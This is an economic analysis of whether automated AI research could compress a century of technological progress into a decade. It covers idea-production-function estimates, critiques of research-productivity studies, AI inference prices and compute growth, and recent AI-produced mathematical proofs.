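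Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this in their working paper, where they call their definition convenient and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages because the theories they were testing are about percentage growth. The charge of inconsistency seems fair to me, and it weakens the claim that the same thing is happening everywhere. But it goes too far to say that the method guarantees its result, because the same method showed research productivity rising in the cotton data and in the 1990s.

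For the whole economy, research productivity fell whether growth is measured in percentages or in fixed amounts. It fell 41-fold in percentage terms, but technology rose about 3.3-fold over the same period, so the fall in fixed amounts was about 12-fold. For corn, the fall would be roughly 26-fold instead of 52-fold if yields had doubled. Measuring in fixed amounts reverses the result only where β is below 1, and chips are the only such technology in the table. The choice of measure doesn't matter in the idea production function, since a β of 0.2 describes chips correctly whether one says their ideas are getting harder or easier to find.

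Guzey and colleagues also doubt that we can generalize from the history of one technology to research as a whole. When vacuum tubes reached their limits, for example, engineers moved on to transistors. Perhaps research always becomes less productive within a field while new fields keep opening up. Bloom and colleagues accept that case studies can't rule this out, so they rely on figures for the whole economy, which include the new fields. Guzey and colleagues reject those figures too, because they think TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. TFP is certainly crude, but studying economic growth requires some measure of how ideas affect production.

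### Research on new products, and research that protects old ones

Bloom and colleagues point out a loophole in their argument. The number of people inventing entirely new products could have stayed constant while all the additional researchers worked on improving existing ones. Research on new products could then be as productive as ever, even though total research effort rose 23-fold and growth didn't rise. They think this is unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people inventing new products stays constant as the population grows. Their reason is theoretical, and data on how much research goes into new products would be more convincing.

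Another possibility is that companies increasingly do research to protect their market position. A drug company might patent dozens of small variations on a medicine to keep competitors out. Such work counts as R&D spending but adds little to productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention this explanation. They also point to the fall in publicly funded research as a share of American GDP, which may have left companies with fewer basic discoveries to build on. They don't estimate how much of the decline either could explain.

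If defensive research explained a large part of the decline, the true β would be lower than 3.1, because fewer of the added researchers would have been looking for useful ideas. This would only partly help an economy with AI researchers, because ideas would be easier to find than the estimates suggest, but companies would have the same reasons to use AI research defensively.

### Are the researchers getting worse?

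Even if ideas are no harder to find, research productivity can fall because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

One argument is that when few people do research, those few are likely to be unusually good at it. The number of researchers in the US rose about sixfold from its 1960 level, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Much of the increase came from the spread of college education, which brought in people who would not have gone to college in 1960.

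Ability isn't directly observable, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings, using a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They used surveys of the same people in different years to compare typical researchers with those who might easily have done something else. Researchers who stayed in research between 2013 and 2015 earned about 6% more than those who moved in or out, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are worse at research than those firmly inside it. The model also has to match the rise in inequality among researchers' earnings since 1960. One possible reason for that rise is that the profession now takes in a wider range of ability.

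Bloom and colleagues thought they had already allowed for differences in researchers' ability, since a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to R&D spending. Ekerdt and Wu show why dividing that spending by average pay undoes the correction. Suppose one very able researcher earns $100,000, and a laboratory later spends the same money on two people who are each half as able and earn $50,000. The laboratory is buying the same amount of research, but if average pay has also fallen to $50,000, dividing spending by average pay gives two researchers instead of one.

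Bloom and colleagues have a partial answer. They repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of skilled wages and found similar results. GDP per person doesn't fall just because research takes in weaker recruits. But pay for skilled work has grown faster than average income in recent decades, so this check probably overstates the rise in research effort too.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the earnings. The supplement to the published version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), compares two generations of young Americans and finds that the test scores of those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later generation. Other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu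 acknowledge that the later inventors may have been less experienced, or may have needed longer to learn what was already known. The second explanation would be a case of ideas getting harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu's own count of researchers since 1960 gives a β of 1.8, well below 3.1, even before adjusting for ability. Adjusting for ability multiplies their predicted long-run growth rate by 1.85, which implies a β of about 1.

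Falling average ability among researchers can be mistaken for duplicated work. If the number of researchers rises sixfold while their average ability halves, effective research rises only threefold. Someone who saw only the headcount might attribute the shortfall to duplication and estimate λ at about 0.6. Ekerdt and Wu separate the two effects because duplication gets worse as the number of researchers grows, while average ability falls only as researchers' share of the workforce rises. That share cannot rise forever, so the decline in ability must eventually stop.

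The difference matters for AI as well. Copies of one AI system are all equally able, so adding more wouldn't lower their average ability. But they might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas.

### Harder ideas or harder growth?

None of the work so far counts ideas directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to do so using patents. They built a 45-year panel covering the patenting of every firm in the United States, which let them measure separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth goes with those patents.

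The average number of patents per unit of R&D rose over the period. The elasticity of patents with respect to R&D, which is the percentage rise in patents that goes with a 1% rise in research inputs, stayed flat or rose. Firms could be getting more patents by patenting trivial things, so the first version of the paper (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) also examined citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, using six measures of research input. Those elasticities were also flat or rising.

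Firms whose patenting grows faster also tend to have faster growth in output per worker. This relationship has been fairly steady, with no sign that firms have become worse at turning patents into growth. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. A firm in the 2010s would typically have grown more slowly than a firm in the 1980s with the same growth in patenting.

Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' innovative efforts contribute as much to growth as they did four decades ago. If so, something else has slowed firms' growth. The data don't identify the cause, but firms may benefit less from other people's discoveries or make fewer small, unpatented improvements.

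This contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests. Patents are not a fixed quantity of technology, and a steady number of patents a year need not produce steady exponential growth. Fort and colleagues report a relationship between the *growth* of patenting and the growth of productivity. If that is how research works, and patents rise roughly in line with research effort, a firm has to keep expanding its research to keep its productivity growing. Growth works the same way in Jones's model, where β is above 0.

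Their findings do make it more plausible that some of the slowdown in TFP growth had causes outside research. If λ is 1, that favours a β closer to 2.6 than to 3.1. It also suggests that a large increase in research effort might raise growth less than we would expect from its effect on patents, because part of growth comes from whatever has been declining outside research.

### Are discoveries less disruptive?

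A separate dispute concerns the kind of discoveries researchers make. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored about 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work obsolete. It scores close to −1 if later papers cite it together with that earlier work. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The average fell because researchers published much more of everything else while the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same each year.

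Missing data can seriously distort the index. If a database records no references for a paper, the index can't count later citations to those references, and the paper automatically scores 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) showed that such entries were much more common among older papers, that a plotting error had hidden them in the original graphs, and that most of the papers did have references. They attributed the reported decline to these entries. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder (2024) found a similar problem in the patent analysis, which left out citations to patents granted before 1976 and so made the patents of the early 1980s look more disruptive than they were. When they restored those citations, much of the decline disappeared.

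Park, Leahey, Funk and further colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant for both papers and patents when they leave out entries without references, even with their critics' data and methods. With tens of millions of papers, even a small decline can be statistically significant, and the two sides disagree about whether this one is large enough to matter. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a discovery and something it was built on. That lowers the discovery's score even if the discovery is just as important.

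This evidence is of little help in estimating β. The index measures how scientists cite each other, and a discovery that extends earlier work can raise productivity as much as one that replaces it. Even if disruptiveness really has fallen a lot, we can't infer from that how much more research effort the next doubling of technology will take.

### Which values to use

The estimates of β vary much more than the precision of "3.1" suggests. Ekerdt and Wu list several from earlier work. Jones (2002) considered values of about 3, 5 and 20, Fernald and Jones (2014) used 2.6, and Michael Peters (2019) got 0.12 from the effects of the mass expulsions into West Germany after the Second World War. Peters's study benefits from a sudden change in population that had nothing to do with technology. But a region can grow by attracting firms and borrowing ideas from elsewhere, which a whole economy at the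 frontier can't do to the same extent, so I would give his estimate little weight here.

λ is even less certain. Bloom and colleagues say that there is no consensus on its value. They used 1 in their main results, and 0.75 only to check that research productivity still fell. Kremer had even allowed for a λ above 1, in case researchers make each other more productive. λ is probably lower for a sudden increase in effort than for a gradual one, because it takes time for people to spread out over different problems. Nobody has observed an increase as sudden as the one AI might bring.

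The table shows the β that the US data imply for several values of λ.

| λ | β, blaming the whole TFP slowdown on harder ideas | β, if the slowdown had other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The ratio λ/β, which determines the size of the level effect, is between about 0.3 and 0.4 throughout the table. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability would raise it to about 1.

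A reasonable central case is a λ of 0.75, which is an assumption, and a β of 2.4. Any λ from 0.5 to 1 is plausible, and most serious estimates of β for the whole economy fall between about 1 and 3. If Ekerdt and Wu are right about ability, the low end of the β range deserves more weight for AI than for people. Within these ranges, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort could eventually double the technology level, if λ/β is 0.3, or raise it tenfold, if λ/β is 1.

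## How much more research effort would a century in a decade take?

Making technology advance ten times as fast for a decade would take more than ten times as many researchers, because some would duplicate each other's work and faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, roughly doubling every year. The world has about ten million researchers, so by the end it would need the equivalent of six billion. Jones estimated that poorer countries could still expand the pool of research talent by a factor of three to seven, so the rest would have to come from AI.

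The calculation uses the idea production function with an assumed λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy imply for that λ. At this stage, it assumes that research requires only thinking, without laboratories or experiments.

### From ten times the speed to 600 times the effort

On the path without AI, research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. A century in a decade means technology growth of about 12.5% a year instead. To reach that speed at once, research effort has to jump by more than a factor of ten, because of duplication:

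10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

Effort then has to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find ten times as fast as before. It took 4% a year to offset the old rise in difficulty, so it now takes 40% a year. Over ten years, that comes to:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

A 620-fold rise over ten years averages about 90% a year. But a 21.5-fold jump on the first day isn't realistic. If effort builds up gradually, the early years contribute less and the later ones have to contribute more. MacAskill and Moorhouse solved that case numerically and found that effort would have to grow by around 100% a year. Doubling every year for ten years is a 1,024-fold rise, so "600 or more" is the low end of their answer.

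### A formula for checking the answer

The idea production function has an exact solution, which makes it easy to try other assumptions. The equation was:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by A^β moves the difficulty term to the left:

A^β × growth of A = α × S^λ

When A grows by 1%, A^β grows by about β%. The left side, multiplied by β, is therefore the amount by which A^β rises in a year. Now set today's technology level to 1, and write S0 for today's research effort and g0 for today's growth rate of technology, 1.25%. Since g0 = α × S0^λ, the yearly rise in A^β is β × g0 × (S/S0)^λ. Adding up all the years gives:

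A^β = 1 + β × g0 × (the sum over time of (S/S0)^λ)

Each year of research at today's level adds 1 to the sum. A year with 16 times as many researchers adds 16^0.75, or 8. A year with a given number of researchers adds the same amount to A^β whether it comes first or last.

Over an ordinary century, effort grows by 4% a year, so the yearly contribution grows by 3% a year. With continuous compounding, the contributions over a hundred years add up to (e^3 − 1)/0.03, or about 636. Then A^β is 1 + 0.03 × 636, or about 20, and A is 20^(1/2.4), or about 3.5. This matches the 3.5-fold rise in technology expected from a century of growth at 1.25% a year.

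A century of growth in a decade would therefore take 636 years' worth of today's research, after allowing for duplication, or about 64 years' worth each year.

### Three paths through the decade

The simplest way to get 64 a year is to raise research effort to about 250 times today's level (64^(1/0.75)) and hold it there. The table compares this with two other paths to the same technology level.

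| Path of research effort | Effort in the first month (today = 1) | Effort at the end | Years of progress in the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiple | 254 | 254 | 79 |
| Progress steady at ten times the old rate | 21.5 | 1,180 | 50 |
| Effort grows at a constant rate, 2.2-fold a year | 1 | 2,740 | 22 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the second path at 620. The difference is entirely due to compounding. They add 40% once a year, which multiplies effort by 29 over the decade, while continuous growth at the same rate multiplies it by 55. In the third path, the formula gives slightly faster growth than their one doubling a year. A doubling every year would bring about 81 years of progress.

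The multiple at the end of the decade is a poor measure of how much research a path takes in total. It varies more than tenfold across the table, while the total varies much less. The constant path takes about 2,500 times what researchers now do in a year, and the path of constant growth takes about 3,500 times. The constant path takes the least because duplication is worst when a lot of research happens at once.

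The timing of progress would also differ greatly between the paths. With a constant 254-fold effort, the first year would bring about 36 years of progress and the last year about three. If effort grew 2.2-fold a year, most of the century's progress would come in the second half of the decade, and technology would still be growing by nearly 24% a year at the end. A gradual build-up of AI research effort would more closely resemble the second path, so the first few years could be fairly unremarkable even if the prediction were correct.

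These calculations use MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions and show what the idea production function implies if it holds at speeds nobody has observed.

### How much the answer depends on λ and β

With Bloom and colleagues' main values, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the constant multiple falls from 254 to 134. β doesn't affect this multiple. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, but the human workforce that sets the standard for a century would face the same rise in difficulty as the AI systems. Whatever β is, the decade has to supply the same sum of research as the century, so the multiple depends only on duplication and the 4% growth rate.

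| λ | Constant multiple needed | Final multiple if progress is steady at ten times the old rate | Final multiple if effort grows at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 550 | 910 |
| 0.75 | 254 | 1,180 | 2,740 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 5,460 | 27,000 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jones and John Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also think λ may be closer to 1 for AI than for people, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication to the falling ability of human researchers. If so, the first row applies, and 600-fold is a fair estimate.

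β does matter if a century means a repeat of the past hundred years' growth, a 3.5-fold rise in technology, whatever the human workforce would have done next. With λ at 0.75, the constant multiple is then about 54 if β is 1 and about 530 if β is 3. The low figure would apply if ideas were much easier to find than Bloom and colleagues estimate. In that case, though, human researchers growing by 4% a year would also achieve far more than a 3.5-fold rise in the next century, and matching them would still take a 254-fold effort.

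Less than the required effort would still bring a lot of progress. On the central values, a constant tenfold effort over ten years would bring about 33 years of progress, and a constant hundredfold effort would bring about 78.

The same arithmetic limits how much progress even enormous increases in research effort can bring. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in all. They calculate that technology would then rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The exact formula gives 33-fold, or 280 years. Updating the equation only once a year produces their figure, because it treats ideas as equally easy to find throughout the year, even when technology grows by 65% in that time. The error doesn't affect their argument, since 280 years is far more than they need. But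 a ten-million-fold rise in effort is about 3,700 times the increase needed for a century of progress on the same kind of path, and it brings less than three times as much progress.

### If extra researchers help less and less

A constant λ means that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage. With λ at 0.75, going from ten million researchers to twenty million makes progress 68% faster, and so does going from ten billion to twenty billion. The second claim is much harder to believe. Some research has to happen in order, because one result determines what to try next. As the number of researchers grows, they run out of tasks to do in parallel, and eventually adding another billion would not speed up progress.

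The economist Phil Trammell suggested to MacAskill and Moorhouse a way to represent this. Progress depends on the logarithm of research effort:

growth of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and the units of S are chosen so that a 1% rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.75% today, as in the original equation. The two versions give nearly the same results for small changes in effort but differ for large ones, because in this version each tenfold rise in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to technology growth instead of multiplying it by 5.6.

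This version starts from technology growth of 1.5% a year. A ten-million-fold rise in effort increases that to 19.6%, about 13 times the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is close enough to ten times that "the case no longer seems clear". The case is even weaker than they suggest, because the calculation assumes that the whole rise in effort happens on the first day. If effort instead rises steadily over the decade, technology grows by an average of about 10.6% a year, or seven times the old rate, which would be about 70 years of progress in ten.

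The logarithmic equation also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Restoring it, with β = 2.4, means the ten-million-fold rise produces about 48 years of progress if it happens at once and about 35 if it happens gradually. Changing the shape of one term therefore reduces the estimate from 280 years to 35, even though the change makes no visible difference at today's level of effort.

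The logarithmic version can't describe the past correctly. With these units, it implies that progress would be zero if research effort were about a quarter of today's level. At 4% growth a year, effort was at that level only about 33 years ago, and technology was certainly advancing then. The equation is better understood as a guess about what happens beyond today's level of effort. It is useful because it shows that the optimistic result depends almost completely on λ staying constant.

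Trammell (2026) has since made the objection more general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, arguing that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use productively today. Trammell's example is a robot factory. The factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulation of the production line would let them run many tests in parallel, but somebody has to develop it first, which is itself research.

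In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing it up and putting the results back together. Trammell thinks effort has usually been scarcer. If so, historical estimates of λ come from a period when the ceiling set by that technology hardly mattered, so we can't use them to locate it. The ceiling would also rise as tools improved, so it needn't prevent a century in a decade. But research on how fast it rises has barely begun.

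### Do AI researchers duplicate each other's work?

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence that AI systems duplicate each other's work. In one experiment, several AI workers tried to improve the same program, which reads XML files. Another AI system normally gave each worker its own task. When the experimenters withheld those instructions, all three workers in one round wrote code for the same small feature, and none improved the program. Later in the same run, two workers submitted files that were identical except for the name of one label. The other two runs had similar overlap.

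Three identical attempts are worth no more than one, so λ in that round was effectively zero. But the workers duplicated each other's work because nobody had told them what the others were doing, which is easy to fix. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising AI researchers on tasks that included speeding up small programs for graphics chips. When the researchers shared their results and took on specialised roles, the programs ran in 2% to 28% less time than when each researcher worked alone. Sharing results without specialised roles worked less well in all seven comparisons.

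These experiments involve a few AI systems on narrow problems, and a λ measured on three workers is weak evidence about λ for three billion. But they do show that duplication depends heavily on how research is organised, so λ isn't a fixed property of research. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know and needs no training. At present, however, they think too much alike. Trammell gives the example that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

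Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI systems the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra ones stop helping. Experimenters would have to separate that effect from the problem getting harder as the groups made progress. If extra systems did stop helping, that would count against a constant λ, at least for that kind of problem.

### How far the data stretch

The estimate of β comes from seven or eight decades in which US research effort rose 23-fold, but the calculation applies it to a rise of at least 250-fold in one decade.

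Technology rose about 3.3-fold over the period of the data, and a century of growth in a decade would raise it another 3.5-fold. The estimate therefore assumes that difficulty keeps rising as it has over a further rise of about the same size. The 280-year result is much more speculative because it assumes the pattern holds for a 33-fold rise.

The assumed value of λ is much shakier, because duplication is probably worse when research expands suddenly. Bloom and colleagues give the example of research effort doubling within a single year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation requires about ten such doublings in a row.

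Technologies may also have limits. No engine can do more work than the energy in its fuel allows, and no solar panel can produce more energy than the light that falls on it. In the idea production function, however, more effort always brings more progress. A limit on one technology needn't stop the whole economy, because researchers can move to others, but if many important technologies came close to their limits at once, β would rise. If β were 4.8 from now on, twice the central value, raising technology 3.5-fold in ten years would take a constant effort of about 5,900 times today's, instead of 254.

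### Lags, and the century that humans would have had

MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a lag between research and technology would only postpone the fast decade, provided that every idea takes the same time to become technology and researchers can keep working in the meantime. But how much progress a decade contains then depends heavily on which ten years we count. If research effort grows 2.2-fold a year and ideas take three years to become technology, the first ten years of rising effort would bring only about half a century of progress, and the next three years would bring the other half.

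A lag slows progress more if researchers can't take the next step until the last one is in use. If each round of improvement to a factory takes two years, a decade allows only five rounds, compared with fifty in an ordinary century. To match the century's progress, each round would have to achieve as much as ten ordinary ones. More researchers can prepare each round better, but they can't make up for the missing rounds just by starting more projects.

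By contrast, the assumption that human research effort would otherwise keep growing by 4% a year makes the target harder than it needs to be. The population is now growing by about 1% a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, and the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. If research effort also grew by only 1% a year, a hundred years of human research would roughly double the technology level instead of raising it 3.5-fold. Achieving that in ten years would take about 37 times today's research effort throughout the decade, rather than 254 times.

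## How much research effort does AI supply, and how fast could it grow?

The number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to produce a century of progress in a decade, so the prediction depends on how quickly AI research effort grows. Nobody measures this directly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated from the price of running an AI model and the number of chips available to run it that it could grow 25-fold a year. Even their cautious estimate of fivefold is more than twice the 2.2-fold yearly growth needed for a century of progress in a decade. Newer data on prices and chips broadly support their estimates. The harder part is estimating how much research a given number of AI systems would do.

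### Counting copies

Once developers have trained a model, they can run many copies of it at once, each working on a different problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse use two factors to estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. The first is the falling price of inference (running a trained model) at a fixed level of ability. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. They treat this 500-fold fall in less than three years as tenfold a year. The second factor is computing capacity for inference, which they think grows about 2.5-fold a year. With ten times as many copies per chip and 2.5 times the capacity, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year.

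MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical reason to expect the tenfold figure for inference efficiency. Developers were putting about ten times more effective computation into training each year, counting both larger training runs and better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that doubling this computation roughly halves the cost of inference at a given ability. They cite two findings. One, from AI players of a simple board game, supports the claim. The other, from language models, implies that halving the cost takes four times the training computation. Efficiency would then improve only 3.2-fold a year, and the number of copies would grow eightfold. The tenfold figure therefore depends mainly on the observed prices.

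They consider 25-fold an underestimate, because developers could use the same advances to run smarter systems instead of more of them. The figure also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use software tools. Anthropic informally estimated those gains at threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

In the cautious case, AI reaches parity with human researchers just as a shortage of electric power stops training runs from getting larger. After that, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and inference capacity doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

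At either rate, the early growth would be easy to miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI systems that do the work of 100,000 expert researchers, alongside about ten million human ones. The table shows the combined research effort of humans and AI if the number of human researchers stays constant.

| Years from the start | Total effort if AI grows 25-fold a year (humans alone = 1) | Total effort if AI grows fivefold a year |
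|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 157 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3,907 | 7.25 |

At the faster rate, AI's research effort would take two years to grow from 1% of the human total to six times the human total. So the fact that AI contributes little today is only weak evidence that it won't contribute a lot soon.

### Prices and chips in 2026

The most thorough price data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

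The price of achieving a given score with AI falls fastest soon after AI first reaches it. The price drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A decade of research after AI matches human researchers would depend on the price of human-level research throughout, so the slower rate may be the better guide to most of that decade, unless developers switch to smarter systems.

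Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

Computing capacity has grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too.

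MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the fall in inference prices by the growth in chips, which counts some progress twice. Cheaper chips lower the price of inference and also let companies buy more chips with the same money. We can avoid this by dividing spending on running AI by the price of running one copy. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year if capacity grows 2.5-fold, and about 2.2-fold if capacity grows 3.3-fold.

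| Yearly fall in the price of a given ability | Growth in copies if capacity grows 2.5-fold | Growth in copies if capacity grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average in Epoch AI's data) | 22-fold | 29-fold |
| 10-fold (top of the range in *The Price of Progress*) | 17-fold | 22-fold |
| 4.7-fold (two years after a model first reaches a score) | 8-fold | 10-fold |

The 25-fold estimate holds up well for abilities AI has only recently acquired. For older ones, eight- to tenfold is more realistic, which is still above the cautious case. All these figures are somewhat too high if part of the fall in prices came from companies accepting smaller profits or larger losses, since lower margins don't let a chip run more copies.

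Chips have also improved at inference in ways that raw computing speed doesn't capture. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew almost twice as much as computing capacity. The lower prices already reflect much of this gain, so adding it to the table would again be double counting.

If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for ten more years and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise almost 180-fold. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Even starting from $300 billion, a 180-fold rise would take annual spending to more than $50 trillion, around half of what the world economy now produces. In the cautious case,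 spending would have to rise 19-fold, to less than $6 trillion, which is enormous but conceivable. Faster growth in capacity would probably require AI to make chips much cheaper, or the economy to grow very quickly.

Research also competes with every other use of AI for computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the share of inference devoted to research stays constant. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, AI research effort would grow tenfold, but this is less than one year's growth at 25-fold a year, and the share can't rise tenfold many times.

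### Copies and researchers

Measured only by hours worked, AI could soon supply many times more labor than the world's human researchers. Li and Bye estimate that the chips expected to be produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Their estimate accounts for the supply of the memory these chips need. Because agents can work around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Between 1.4% and 7% of these agents would be enough to match the hours of all ten million human researchers.

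An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, and Li and Bye say the quality of the work varies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two most capable models on its general index.

A large number of weaker systems may not make up for this. A million systems slightly worse than a good researcher might be worth much less than a million researchers. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat "the World", a team for which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that smarter AI systems would be worth far more than extra copies, but the same reasoning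 applies when weaker systems are compared with human researchers.

The value of extra attempts depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check every proof. With 459 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%. The World had no such check and could only vote. Without a check, extra attempts produce more answers to sort through. More attempts don't help if the problem is beyond the system's ability, and they help less if every copy tends to make the same mistake.

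If copies of one model also duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ might be only 0.5 for them, compared with 0.75 for people. A 25-fold increase in copies would then speed up progress as much as an 8.5-fold increase in human researchers, because 25^0.5 and 8.5^0.75 are both about 5. The cautious case, a fivefold increase in copies, would match a 2.9-fold increase in human researchers, which is still more than a century of growth in a decade would require. With a constant λ, the cautious case would fall short only if λ for copies were below about 0.37.

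Even if AI researchers avoid duplication, firms may choose to have them work on minor improvements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that invent by combining existing ideas. Combining very different ideas fails more often but produces bigger advances when it works, and AI makes such combinations easier. But AI also helps competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time. Under some conditions, firms try more ambitious combinations as they automate their first research tasks, then less ambitious ones as they automate more. Knowledge may still grow faster because inventions come more often. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how close real firms are to the turning point.

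Measuring AI's research effort in "equivalent human researchers" can mislead, because the amount of human work AI replaces doesn't measure the value of the results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output by experiment would have taken 300 billion hours of research. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 15 years of work for every researcher in the world. Biology didn't advance by that much in a year. Nobody would have paid for most of those experiments, and they would have revealed things that a predicted shape doesn't.

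The idea of parity has the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point where AI has the same effect as doubling the number of human researchers, but elsewhere they describe it as AI being able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. AI could meet the first definition long before the second. If AI did half of every researcher's work at negligible cost, each researcher could finish twice as many projects, which would meet the first definition. But more copies of the AI would then add nothing, because every project would still need a human to do the other half.

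More generally, if AI does a share s of the work and people have to do the rest, research effort can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). If AI does 90% of the work, effort can rise at most tenfold. A century of growth in a decade would take a constant 254-fold effort, which requires AI to do 99.6% of the work. After parity, research effort can therefore grow 25-fold or even fivefold a year only if people have almost no essential work left.

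### Proofs, proteins and enzymes

AI has come closest to this in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same area. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed a day later.

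That month OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is computationally intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). So these systems can do more than search through known methods.

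In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and explained the result.

Many very able people had already tried and failed to solve problems like these, so adding average researchers was never a realistic alternative, and any headcount understates AI's contribution. But AI's effect on the technology level is probably small for now, because the older network algorithms were already so close to the best possible speed that few users would notice the improvement.

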